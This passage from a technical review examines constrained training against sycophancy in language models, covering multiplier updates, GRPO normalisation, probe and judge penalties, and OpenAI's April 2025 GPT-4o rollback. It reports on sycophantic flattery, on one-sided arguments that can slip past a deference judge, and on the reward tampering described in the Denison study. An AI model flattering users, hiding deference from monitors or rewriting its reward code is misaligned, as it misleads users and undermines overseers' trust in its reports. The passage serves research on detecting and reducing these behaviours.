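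Zhang and colleagues also address the problem that a network can represent only some of the policies available to the exact solution. They call the largest mismatch ν, measured both by the distance between distributions and by the difference in KL divergence. Their method trains the model for a fixed λ, measures the score, updates λ and trains again. If each round of training finds the best network for its λ, and λ reaches its best value, the final score differs from the ideal one by at most a constant times √ν.

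The square root makes this a weak guarantee unless ν is tiny. For the 30% illustration, the bound is about 3.3 · √ν. A mismatch of 0.01 would allow the agreement rate to exceed the threshold by 33 percentage points, and a mismatch of 0.0001 would allow 3.3 points. These are worst cases, so a real run may do much better. Zhang and colleagues expect ν to be small because large networks can approximate almost any function, but training may fail to find a good approximation. When they allow for noisy measurements and imperfect training, they prove convergence only for the best model reached during training.

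A claim that constrained training keeps a metric below a ceiling "at convergence" depends on what converges, because the average model, the best model and the last model can have very different scores. We also can't infer from the theorem that a particular run has converged. The practical check is to freeze the final model and measure it on fresh prompts.

### Thresholds that no model can meet

All of these guarantees assume that some policy scores below the threshold by a margin. This assumption seems easy to meet for harmfulness because, as Du and colleagues point out, a model that refuses every harmful request will usually score that low. A model that always corrects the user would likewise meet any limit on agreement with false claims, at least with a perfect detector.

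A threshold can be impossible to meet if a noisy detector flags more replies at random than the threshold allows. Two constraints can also conflict. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% agreement with false claims and at least 95% agreement with true ones, but the model cannot tell whether 20% of the claims are true or false. To reach 95% on the true claims, it has to agree with at least three quarters of those it cannot judge, so it will also agree with at least 15% of the false claims. Restricting the test to facts the model knows would remove this conflict.

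When no policy meets the threshold, λ keeps growing. With the additive rule, it rises by at least η times the smallest possible excess at every update. With the rule in Safe RLHF, it grows much faster because each increase depends on λ. If α is 0.04, λ starts at 1 and the excess stays at 1, then λ passes 10 on the 24th update and 200,000 on the 28th, unless the program caps it. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the model's updates from growing with λ, but the reward's share falls to almost nothing. The model then trains almost entirely to lower the cost, however much helpfulness it loses.

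A threshold that only just allows a solution can cause a milder version of the same trouble. Zhou and colleagues restate a standard bound on the best value of λ:

best λ ≤ (reward of the best permitted policy − reward of a safer policy) / (the safer policy's margin below the threshold)

If a policy gives up one unit of reward to get 5 points below the threshold, the bound on λ is 20. If it gets only one point below, the bound is 100. λ takes many updates to reach such values, and a cap may stop it too early. Du and colleagues cap λ at twice an upper estimate of the ratio between the reward given up and the margin below the threshold. In practice they set this estimate by trial and error, so a poor choice could leave the constraint too weak even when a solution exists.

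A developer cannot tell from a steadily rising λ whether the threshold is impossible to meet or training is just slow. One way to check is to train a copy of the model only to lower the score. If the copy gets below the threshold, the threshold can be met, and the original training loop needs more time or better step sizes. If it doesn't, the answer is less certain, because the copy's training may also have fallen short.

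### Did the runs reach their limits?

The best-known result from Safe RLHF is a fall in harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for three rounds and had crowdworkers label its replies to a separate set of evaluation prompts. These human labels are stronger evidence than a low score from the cost model. But the training loop constrained the cost model's average output, not the share of harmful replies. Between rounds, the researchers also collected new preference data, retrained both scoring models, searched for prompts that drew harmful replies from the latest model, and tightened the threshold from 0 to −3. The fall therefore resulted from the whole procedure, and it is unknown how much the multiplier contributed.

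A comparison with fixed penalties in the first round better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. In the idealised problem, the right fixed weight would do as well as the adaptive multiplier. The multiplier's advantage here may have come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight may have been between the ones they tried.

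The experiments also compared two cost signals. One was a cost model trained both on labels that mark replies as harmful or harmless and on comparisons of which reply is worse. The other was the raw output of a safety classifier, which reduced harmfulness much less. This complicates the case for training a sycophancy detector on labels alone, because although labels define the threshold, comparisons may give the model more useful guidance on how to improve.

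In the later tests described above, Safe RLHF exceeded the strictest limits that Chittepu and colleagues set, but ended far below the limit in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. A score far below the limit means either that the model would now stay under it without the penalty, or that λ rose too high and training stopped before it came back down. In the second case, the model would lose helpfulness without any benefit that the developer asked for.

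Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model lands on its threshold. They required Alpaca-7B's average safety score to improve by at least 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 points and compared two ways of setting λ. The one-shot method calculates λ from the ideal solution before training, then trains the model once. It tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. The multi-shot method starts from the same λ but adjusts it after each pass through the data, and it came closer to the target across the range.

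This result matters for the formula of Shapira and colleagues, which also computes a penalty from the base model's replies. If sycophancy behaves like harmfulness in this respect, a developer should use that penalty as a starting value and correct it by measuring the trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested with the same cost model, so their main results concern only the measured score.

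A second experiment set minimum improvements in both harmlessness and humour for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Across 14 pairs of targets, the trained models generally met both. Helpfulness improved less when the targets were higher. It rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2 and fell by 0.02 points when both were 1.0. Combining a sycophancy limit with a minimum rate of agreement with correct claims would also impose two constraints, although these might conflict more directly than harmlessness and humour do.

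Du and colleagues' experiments follow their theory less closely. In the version they analyse, people label fresh replies as safe or unsafe before each change of λ, so λ would respond even to harm that a cost model had missed. Because such labels are expensive, most runs fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. One adaptive run starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and uses a cost model in place of people. After less than an hour of extra training, it scored much better than the model it started from, which suggests that a developer can tune an existing model with a short adaptive phase. The final Safe RLHF model still did better on the harmful-request test. Du and colleagues also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which is closer to the subject of sycophancy. But their main scores there measure helpfulness and harmlessness, not whether the models endorsed the misconceptions.

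### Limiting the reward instead

Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints for a different purpose in 2023. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. As training raised either score, an independent measure of quality first rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point, because beyond it the score is no longer a useful proxy for quality.

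The turning points shifted when the researchers considered both scores together, so they fitted a surface to results from several runs to find the best combination of scores. They used the values in that combination, called proxy points, as thresholds. One variant maximises the rewards but penalises any excess over the proxy points. Another keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The researchers report that the constrained methods improved the independent quality measure.

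For sycophancy, this suggests putting a ceiling on the preference reward as well as on the sycophancy score. Much of the danger from undetected flattery comes from its high reward, and a ceiling on the average reward would weaken the incentive to find more of it. Some incentive would remain, because some prompts could earn more if others earned less. The developer would also need trustworthy ratings to find where extra reward starts to reflect flattery.

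### How group normalisation can weaken the multiplier

Many recent systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply. GRPO avoids training a separate network to predict rewards.

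A simple way to add a constraint is to subtract λ times the cost from each reply's reward and then normalise the result. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising partly cancels an increase in λ, because a larger λ also increases the standard deviation by which the algorithm divides.

Suppose the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, half the replies are flagged as sycophantic, and reward and flag are uncorrelated. At λ = 4, the combined signal has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the effective penalty on a flagged reply is 4 / 2.24 = 1.79. At λ = 10, it is 10 / 5.10 = 1.96. Increasing the multiplier λ by 150% therefore increases the effective penalty by only 10%, and the penalty can never exceed 2.

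Within this group, the ratio of reward to penalty still follows λ, because the division shrinks both equally. But when the algorithm combines groups, a prompt whose replies all go unflagged keeps the full weight of its reward however large λ becomes. If those rewards favour a flattering style that carries over to other prompts, raising λ does little to counteract them. The measured score may then stay above the threshold while λ climbs, just as it would if the threshold were impossible to meet.

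Girgis and colleagues fix this by normalising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. In the example, the penalty relative to the reward is then 8 at λ = 4 and 20 at λ = 10, so it grows in proportion to the multiplier. They compared the two approaches in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava or run its battery low in no more than 1% of cases. Normalising separately made learning more stable. They also report better adherence to the limits in a driving simulation and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance.

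The fix changes the problem being solved, as they acknowledge. Dividing the cost by its standard deviation makes the penalty depend on how common flagged replies are within the group. At the same λ, the penalty for a flagged reply is about 50% larger when it is the only one flagged in a group of eight than when it is one of four flagged. The multiplier from the exact solution is therefore wrong for this method, and the developer has to rely on the loop to find a suitable value.

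Neither version can learn from a group in which every reply gets the same flag, because no reply's flag then differs from the group average. If a model endorses a particular false claim 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will consist entirely of sycophantic replies. Those replies raise the measured score and so raise λ, but the constraint doesn't favor any reply over the others in such a group. The penalty can therefore have the least effect on the prompts where the model is most sycophantic, unless the developer samples larger groups or adds examples of replies that correct the user.

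## Experiments that trained models against a sycophancy score

Researchers who train models against a sycophancy score have so far subtracted a fixed multiple of the score from the reward, or redesigned the reward so that sycophantic replies earn less. Neither method enforces a threshold, so these experiments cannot show whether a constrained run would reach one. But once the multiplier in a constrained run settles at some value λ, it penalizes the score just as a fixed penalty with that weight would. The experiments can therefore show how a model lowers its score under such a penalty, and what else changes.

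### A penalty based on the reward model's activations

An early attempt looked for sycophancy inside the reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on the activations of a reward model as it read sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. The probe's score S is positive for replies it classifies as sycophantic and negative for the rest. They then replaced the reward R with

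R − λ · S

They had OpenChat-3.5, an open-weight model, write 32 reviews of each poem in a calibration set, then set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward across those reviews. This keeps the penalty from dominating the reward, but the chosen λ doesn't correspond to any particular level of sycophancy.

The test also had the model review poems, each under three conditions: with no opinion from the user, after the user said they really liked the poem, and after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 then judged whether each of the last two reviews was more positive than the first. The positivity gap is the percentage of poems for which the "like" review was judged more positive, minus the same percentage for the "dislike" review. If these were 80% and 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A larger gap means that the user's opinion influences the review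 more.

Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, on 300 poems. The gap grew with N when they selected reviews by the ordinary reward, and shrank when they selected them by the penalised reward. They did not use GPT-4's comparisons to select reviews, so the result does not merely reflect the probe's own scores.

However, best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so the model could not learn wordings that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman chose this method because it is easier to run than reinforcement learning, and they warn that probes can be brittle. The positivity gap would also fail to detect a model that praises every poem regardless of the user's opinion, because its gap would be zero.

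A constraint on the average of S could also fail because S has no lower limit. One reply with a very negative score could offset several sycophantic ones, as can happen with harmfulness scores. Constraining the fraction of replies with S > 0 would prevent this.

### Two detectors that disagree after training

A 2026 Stanford course project trained Qwen2.5-7B against a sycophancy score. The task was a set of school science questions with two options, A and B. In every prompt, the user claimed to be fairly sure of the wrong option. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and then choose.

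A GPT-4.1-mini judge gave each reply a deference score from 0 to 100 for how far the reasoning accepted the user's belief. All three training runs used GRPO. One run gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other two, with different random seeds, used the same reward minus the deference score divided by 100.

The project also measured sycophancy from the model's activations. The author derived a direction, called a persona vector, by contrasting instructions to please the user with instructions to be accurate, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did. More sycophantic replies should have higher projections onto this direction. When the author added twice the vector to the original model's activations, a judge's sycophancy score for its replies rose from 4 to 90 on a separate set of questions.

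The table gives changes from the original model on 200 held-out prompts.

| Reward | Correct answers | Deference score | Activation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness minus deference, seed 0 | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness minus deference, seed 1 | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Both measures penalised | +0.5 points | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

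With the deference penalty, the judge's sycophancy score fell in both seeds, while the activation measure of sycophancy rose slightly in both. The activation measure rose at all five layers the author examined, and it rose more in later layers.

The evidence suggests that the model did not learn to hide its sycophancy from the judge. There were only two options and the user always backed the wrong one, so a model that answers correctly more often endorses the user's claim less often. Correct answers increased in both runs, so the judge was right about the direction of change in the model's final answers. The activation measure may have responded to something else in the replies, such as their tone or how closely they discussed the user's claim. People could check this by reading a sample of the trained model's replies, which would also supply the missed share that the error identity needs.

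The activation measure rose because the trained model wrote different replies. When the original model read those replies, its measure rose by 0.32, about the same as the 0.29 measured with the trained model, so the training had not noticeably changed how the model represents a given text.

The effects are also small. A rise of 0.292 is about 13% of the measure's standard deviation across prompts. Rewarding only correctness lowered the deference score by 2.97, so the penalty may account for as little as 1.5 points of the fall in seed 0. The author did not test whether that difference exceeds chance. The penalty's effect on the activation measure is clearer, because rewarding only correctness barely changed it. The author stresses that the project covers one model, one trait, one task and one setting of the weights, and does not claim that activation measures generally detect what judges miss.

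### What happened when both measures were penalised

An obvious response to the disagreement is to penalise both measures, as the last run in the table did by also subtracting the activation measure, divided by its standard deviation, from the reward. The activation measure then fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation, while the deference score did not change significantly. Accuracy barely improved. The project's appendix gives the combined reward without the correctness term, so the small gain in accuracy may be due to that omission rather than to a conflict between the penalties.

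The scales of the two penalties explain much of the result. Lowering the activation measure by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the deference score from 100 to 0. The activation measure used in training, which was computed by the original model, fell by 2.01. This added about 0.9 to the average reward, while the fall in the deference score added less than 0.02.

About 27% of the fall in the activation measure came from changes in how the trained model processed the same text. These changes could not have earned any reward directly, because the reward was computed from the original model's activations. Training against a probe can therefore alter the activations the probe reads in the trained model, even when the reward doesn't depend on them.

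If the developer had required the activation measure in this run to stay at or below its original average, its multiplier would have fallen once the model met that limit, while a second multiplier kept pushing the deference score down. Normalising each measure separately, as Girgis and colleagues propose for GRPO, would also have stopped the measure with more variation from dominating. Nobody has tested whether both scores would then fall together. The author suggests trying other fixed weights first, and using the activation measure to monitor a finished model instead of training against it.

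### Arguments that make agreement look independent

The judge in the Stanford project was instructed to give a low deference score to a reply that reaches the user's answer but justifies it on independent grounds. This is a serious gap, because a model could lower its score by inventing better arguments for the user's view. The reward for correct answers discouraged this in the experiment, but questions about politics or personal conduct have no such check.

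Models already write such arguments without being trained to. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models answering directly with the same models reasoning step by step first. In some prompts, the user or an authority such as a Stanford professor suggested a wrong answer. Reasoning generally reduced sycophancy. On questions GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without a suggestion, it switched to an authority's wrong answer 77% of the time without reasoning and 44% with it. The rate fell from 84% to 21% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models, and the study did not train them, so the figures don't predict what a current model would do if trained with a sycophancy penalty.

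In the replies that remained sycophantic, the reasoning on factual questions often supported a different answer from the suggested one, or no answer, but then abruptly concluded with the suggestion. Less often, it contained false facts or calculation errors that led to the suggestion. On questions without a correct answer, the model usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks. A judge that looks for open deference could miss both the calculation errors and the one-sided arguments.

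Surface features would not help much either, because adding a suggestion to the prompt barely changed the length, vocabulary, sentence structure or sentiment of the reasoning. Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer the activations favoured at successive points in the reasoning of three open-weight models. When the reasoning had introduced the sycophancy, the activations favoured the original answer at the start and moved towards the suggested one as the reasoning continued. A probe that reads the activations only at the start of a reply would miss these cases.

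The detector in a constrained run therefore needs to assess the argument as well as the attitude. On factual questions, it can check whether the final answer is right and whether the reasoning supports it. One-sidedness is harder to detect in a single reply, because leaving out a minor drawback may be reasonable. A more reliable test would ask the model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and compare what the two replies leave out.

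### Separate penalties for separate kinds

One way to close such gaps is to score several behaviours at once. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used pairs of prompts with the same question but opposite evidence. For example, the question might be whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One prompt cites a Finnish pilot in which recipients kept their jobs, and the other cites estimates of cost and lost labour. In both, the user supports the policy, speaking as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. A good model follows the evidence and ignores the user's status.

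The models were trained with GRPO on a reward made of five terms with fixed weights. Most of the terms are computed by a separate classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. It compares the model's reply with what the model wrote without pressure from the user.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards replies that do not contradict the reply written without pressure |
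| Context fidelity | Rewards replies that the unpressured reply supports |
| Position consistency | Rewards taking the side of the evidence when the evidence opposes the user |
| Agreement penalty | Penalises hedging and support for the user's opinion |
| Correctness | Rewards agreement with the reference answer in mathematics and physics |

To test whether the terms had different effects, the researchers removed each in turn and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the pressure-resistance term raised the measured difference between replies under low and high pressure from 0.031 to 0.155, but raised the agreement score only from 0 to 0.007. Removing the agreement penalty raised the agreement score from 0 to 0.287, but raised the difference between replies by only 0.003.

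This extends work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who changed the activations of finished models and found that sycophantic agreement and praise also moved separately. Both results suggest that a developer who wants to limit several kinds of sycophancy needs a score and a threshold for each. Because the same classifier supplied most of the reward and the test scores, the training evidence shows only that the scores can move separately, not that the behaviours do.

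A check in the paper's appendix shows that one of these scores can be unreliable. The researchers wrote artificial replies that always endorsed the user's opinion, and these replies averaged 0.0083 on the agreement score. A model that always agrees would therefore have passed a threshold of 0.01. The paper counts the check as passed because replies that resisted pressure scored lower, at 0. The check only requires the score to rank the two sets correctly, but a threshold also requires the score's values to reflect how sycophantic the replies are.

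The measure of pressure sensitivity has a different flaw. It compares replies under low pressure (from a student) with replies under high pressure (from a Nobel laureate), so a model that gives in completely to both appears insensitive to pressure. The researchers also report how often replies keep the stance the model took without any pressure, which avoids this problem.

Most of the models started with high scores on that second measure. Across seven models, the average share of replies that kept their stance rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. The first phase of training, which used example answers without pressure, made Llama 3.1 much more sensitive to pressure. Reinforcement learning then mostly reversed this increase on factual questions, and the pressure-sensitivity measure ended at 0.031, compared with 0.030 before any training.

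### Transfer to tests the training did not use

A constraint is more useful if lowering one score also reduces related kinds of sycophancy. Mohsin and colleagues tested this on five models with SycophancyEval, which Shapira and colleagues also used. Its prompts look quite different from the data Mohsin and colleagues trained on. Some suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's earlier answer. Others are used to compare how positively the model reviews a text when the user claims to own it and when they don't.

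| Model | Wrong answer suggested | "Are you sure?" | Ownership gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0% → 0% | 0.5 → −1.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 points |

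Training helped on all three tests, so the improvement extended beyond the exact prompts used in training. But every model still accepted a suggested wrong answer more than half the time. A developer would have had little warning of this from results on the type of prompt used in training, where the stance stayed the same in over 95% of replies.

The first improvement is oddly uniform, at 15.9 to 16.9 points for all five models. With 200 prompts per model, chance would usually spread the results more widely. The paper also reports identical scores, to four decimal places, for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions. An independent replication would therefore be stronger evidence than the agreement among the five models.

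Transfer also depended on the kind of pressure. In a test on Llama 3.1, the researchers put the pressure into a story, for instance by having the user mention a professor's opinion. The trained model was less affected by authority and by claims that everyone agrees. On opinion questions, however, it was no less affected when the user described spending years defending a view. This matters for chatbots because people who ask for advice often have an emotional stake in the answer.

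The researchers also report results on ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy in personal advice. Scores for emotional validation and indirectness improved by 11 to 18 points, but scores for accepting the user's framing and siding with the user on moral questions did not improve. They give no table for these results. The pattern is plausible, though, because a model can resist an expert's authority without learning to question an assumption in the user's account. A constraint on agreement under pressure might not reduce those last two kinds of sycophancy.

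### Whether warranted agreement survives

A model trained to resist users may also resist them when they are right. Half of the prompts used by Mohsin and colleagues supply evidence for the user's opinion, which partly tests this. On these prompts, Llama 3.1 kept the stance it took without pressure in 98.4% of factual replies after training, up from 97.9% before, and in 97.3% of opinion replies, up from 94.1%. Training did not make the model contradict users whose opinions the evidence supported.

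The test counts a reply as consistent unless the classifier finds a clear contradiction, so milder over-correction, such as a noncommittal reply to a user who is right, could pass. The reward somewhat encourages such replies because it penalizes agreement even when the evidence supports the user. The context-fidelity term pushes the other way, so the outcome depends on the weights of the two terms. A constraint on the same agreement score would raise the penalty's weight whenever the score exceeded the threshold, and the penalty could eventually outweigh the context-fidelity term.

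In the ownership test, Llama 3.1 was slightly less positive after training about texts that users claimed as their own, with a gap of −1.8 points. This hints at overshooting, but a sample of 200 prompts is too small to distinguish the gap from zero. A ceiling on such a gap should still come with a floor, since a model that is systematically harsh towards authors would satisfy the ceiling.

Clearer evidence of over-correction comes from a reward that contains no sycophancy score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest answers when nobody can check them. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 replies, each containing an answer and a prediction of the share of people who would answer "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common among the replies than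 predicted. If 70% of replies answer "true" and every prediction was 50%, this part of the reward is log(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for "true" and log(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for "false". A second part rewards accurate predictions.

The method needs no correct answers for training, which would be useful on topics where few are available. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group, an answer copied from the user receives less reward on average than an honest one. They do not prove that training reduces sycophancy; the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

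One experiment measured sycophancy as the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the prompt includes a user's opinion. After training, SmolLM3-3B's flip rate on 100 test questions fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points, which could be chance. Unlike the training prompts, the test prompt did not include a request for a prediction, so the improvement carried over to a new format, though the topics and the kind of question stayed the same.

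Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 benefited less. Their flip rates rose by 1 to 3 points under the plain prompt, and none of the three improved significantly under the training prompt. Some had little room to improve; Qwen3, for example, started at 10%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models on five-turn conversations, and all five models then held their position for longer on average, three of them significantly so. That experiment tested the models on the same kinds of conversation they had trained on, so it provides little evidence about whether the gains transfer to other kinds.

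In one failed run, the reward no longer included the part for accurate predictions, and SmolLM3 ended up giving the same answer to every question. Under the training prompt, its flip rate fell by 24 points, but its accuracy with the opinion present fell by 25 points. Under the plain prompt, its flip rate rose by 24 points. The model could still have passed a threshold on the flip rate under the training prompt.

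Phi-3 later collapsed in the same way under the full reward. The researchers' automatic rule selected the version with the lowest flip rate, which gave the same answer with and without the opinion. They overrode the rule and picked an earlier version with a flip rate of 8% and an accuracy of 84% when the opinion was present. To choose it, they had to look at the correct answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

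A flip rate also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Mytsyk and colleagues don't report whether the trained models still agreed with correct opinions. A developer who constrained the flip rate would also need to set at least a minimum accuracy, and preferably the minimum rate of agreement with correct claims described earlier. A model that always gives the same answer never flips, but it scores only 50% on a balanced true-or-false test, so an accuracy requirement even modestly above 50% would exclude it.

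Training SmolLM3 on synthetic examples labeled with correct answers brought its flip rate down to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. A developer who has reliable labels may therefore do better to improve the training data first, then use the constraint to keep sycophancy from returning in later stages.

### Sycophancy that grows because it pays

In several of these experiments, rewarding correct answers was enough to reduce sycophancy. This happened in the Stanford project, where the user was always wrong, and in the Bayesian Truth Serum study, where rewarding only correctness cut SmolLM3's flip rate by 18 points. These results may not mean that a developer who rewards accuracy can do without a sycophancy constraint.

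Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the same kind of reward can have the opposite effect. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. They varied how often the hints were right from 10% to 90% across runs, and trained another set of models without hints.

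They then tested every model on 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. If a model chose a wrong option more often when the hint named it than when the hint named the other one, the hint must have influenced the answer. Models trained on hints that were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, were almost unaffected. The result held across three random seeds for each condition.

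Training makes copying hints more common because copying earns more reward, even though the reward has no term for hints. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so if hints are right half of the time, it can double its accuracy by copying them. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They apply the covariance theorem described earlier to each update, calculating the change in the trait from its covariance with how much the update raises or lowers the probability of each reply. The sum of these calculated changes came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means that the model always copies the hint. The calculation needs the updated model, so it can explain a change but not predict it.

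Whether this behaviour is sycophancy depends on what the model could have worked out for itself. Following a source that is right half of the time is sensible for a model that can only guess. The model also had to answer within 16 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for calculation. Vennemeyer and colleagues would exclude questions that the model cannot answer on its own. But the model still followed the hints on a test where every hint was wrong, which could only reduce its accuracy.

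Real training data could have the same structure. Users are often right, so a model rewarded for correct answers may learn to trust users more than it should. This might help explain why OLMo 3's opinion score rose during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although nobody has tested this.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the unwanted trait from the reward, but they tested neither this nor a constraint. They also trained the model without a KL term. In their setting, a constraint could lower accuracy. If the model can only guess and cannot tell right hints from wrong ones, a strict limit on following wrong hints also stops it from following right ones. With hints that are right half of the time, its accuracy would fall from 50% to 25%. A model that can do the arithmetic would lose much less, so the loss depends on whether training teaches the model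 to answer the questions itself.

The same mechanism applies to traits that a constraint leaves out. If training limits agreement with false claims but the reward model still gives higher scores to praise, praise can become more common for the same reason that copying did. Measuring praise throughout training would reveal the increase, but stopping it would probably require a second constraint or a change to the reward.

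Training away sycophancy may reduce worse behaviour without eliminating it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with political sycophancy. Models that had learned to exploit the early tasks were more likely to exploit later ones, and a few rewrote the code that computed their own reward. Retraining models not to exploit the early tasks made this reward tampering less common but did not eliminate it. The tasks were artificial, and the training did not constrain a sycophancy score. Still, the models had learned sycophancy and tampering in the same series of tasks, so removing one might have been expected to remove the other.

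## What deployed models show

Most of the training experiments used small open-weight models and a few hundred test prompts. Commercial chatbots are much larger and answer millions of users, but their developers publish little about training. OpenAI has published enough about ChatGPT for us to ask whether a limit on a sycophancy score would have stopped a bad release, and whether a lower score in testing meant less sycophancy in use.

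### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

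OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included newer data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

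For example, suppose the primary signal scores a sycophantic reply 1 point below a sound one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the sycophantic reply scores 0.4 lower overall, because 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. If they make up 50%, it scores 0.5 higher. A developer who tuned a fixed penalty for the first mix might have set it to zero, and would have to notice the problem and retune it for the second. A multiplier would rise automatically until it offset the advantage, provided the detector flagged the replies that users were rewarding.

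OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Neither explanation describes a training run that left out one of the changes, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing a small share of users who got the update with users of the old version, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

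OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy, so no sycophancy score could have blocked the update. OpenAI released it because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### What a threshold would have caught

Neither explanation gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, so we can't check whether a given threshold would have stopped it. But a change that became clear within days of release was probably large enough for a modest test to detect. Suppose the previous version gave sycophantic replies to 15% of test prompts and the update to 20%. With 1,000 prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 percentage points, and the 5-point rise would be nearly three times that.

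Choosing the prompts would have been harder, since trivia questions with planted errors could have missed a model that encouraged users to act on angry impulses. OpenAI also found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A test that starts every conversation from scratch would not detect memory's effect.

The A/B test was a poor substitute for a measure of sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the new version. If users reward agreeable replies, a more sycophantic model can do better on such a test. The threshold has to apply to something other than the user approval that drives the sycophancy.

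A limit on increases in sycophancy also needs a fixed reference. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If each update could be 2 points more sycophantic than the last, five updates could add 10 points without breaking the limit. The choice of reference can also determine whether a model passes. In Yang and colleagues' results for SmolLM3, the model's score on the rebuttal test after supervised fine-tuning was below its score at the end of pretraining, but 28.9 points above its score at an intermediate checkpoint just before fine-tuning.

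A developer can also use a threshold only as a release test, so that the model is not trained against the detector. However, a release test does not fix a model that fails it, and if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the test gradually becomes a training target too. Using a constraint during training and a separate detector for the release test would cover more than either alone.

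After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process but did not announce a numerical limit. Testers' impressions would still matter with such a limit, since in April their unease was OpenAI's only warning before release.

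### A trained score and live traffic

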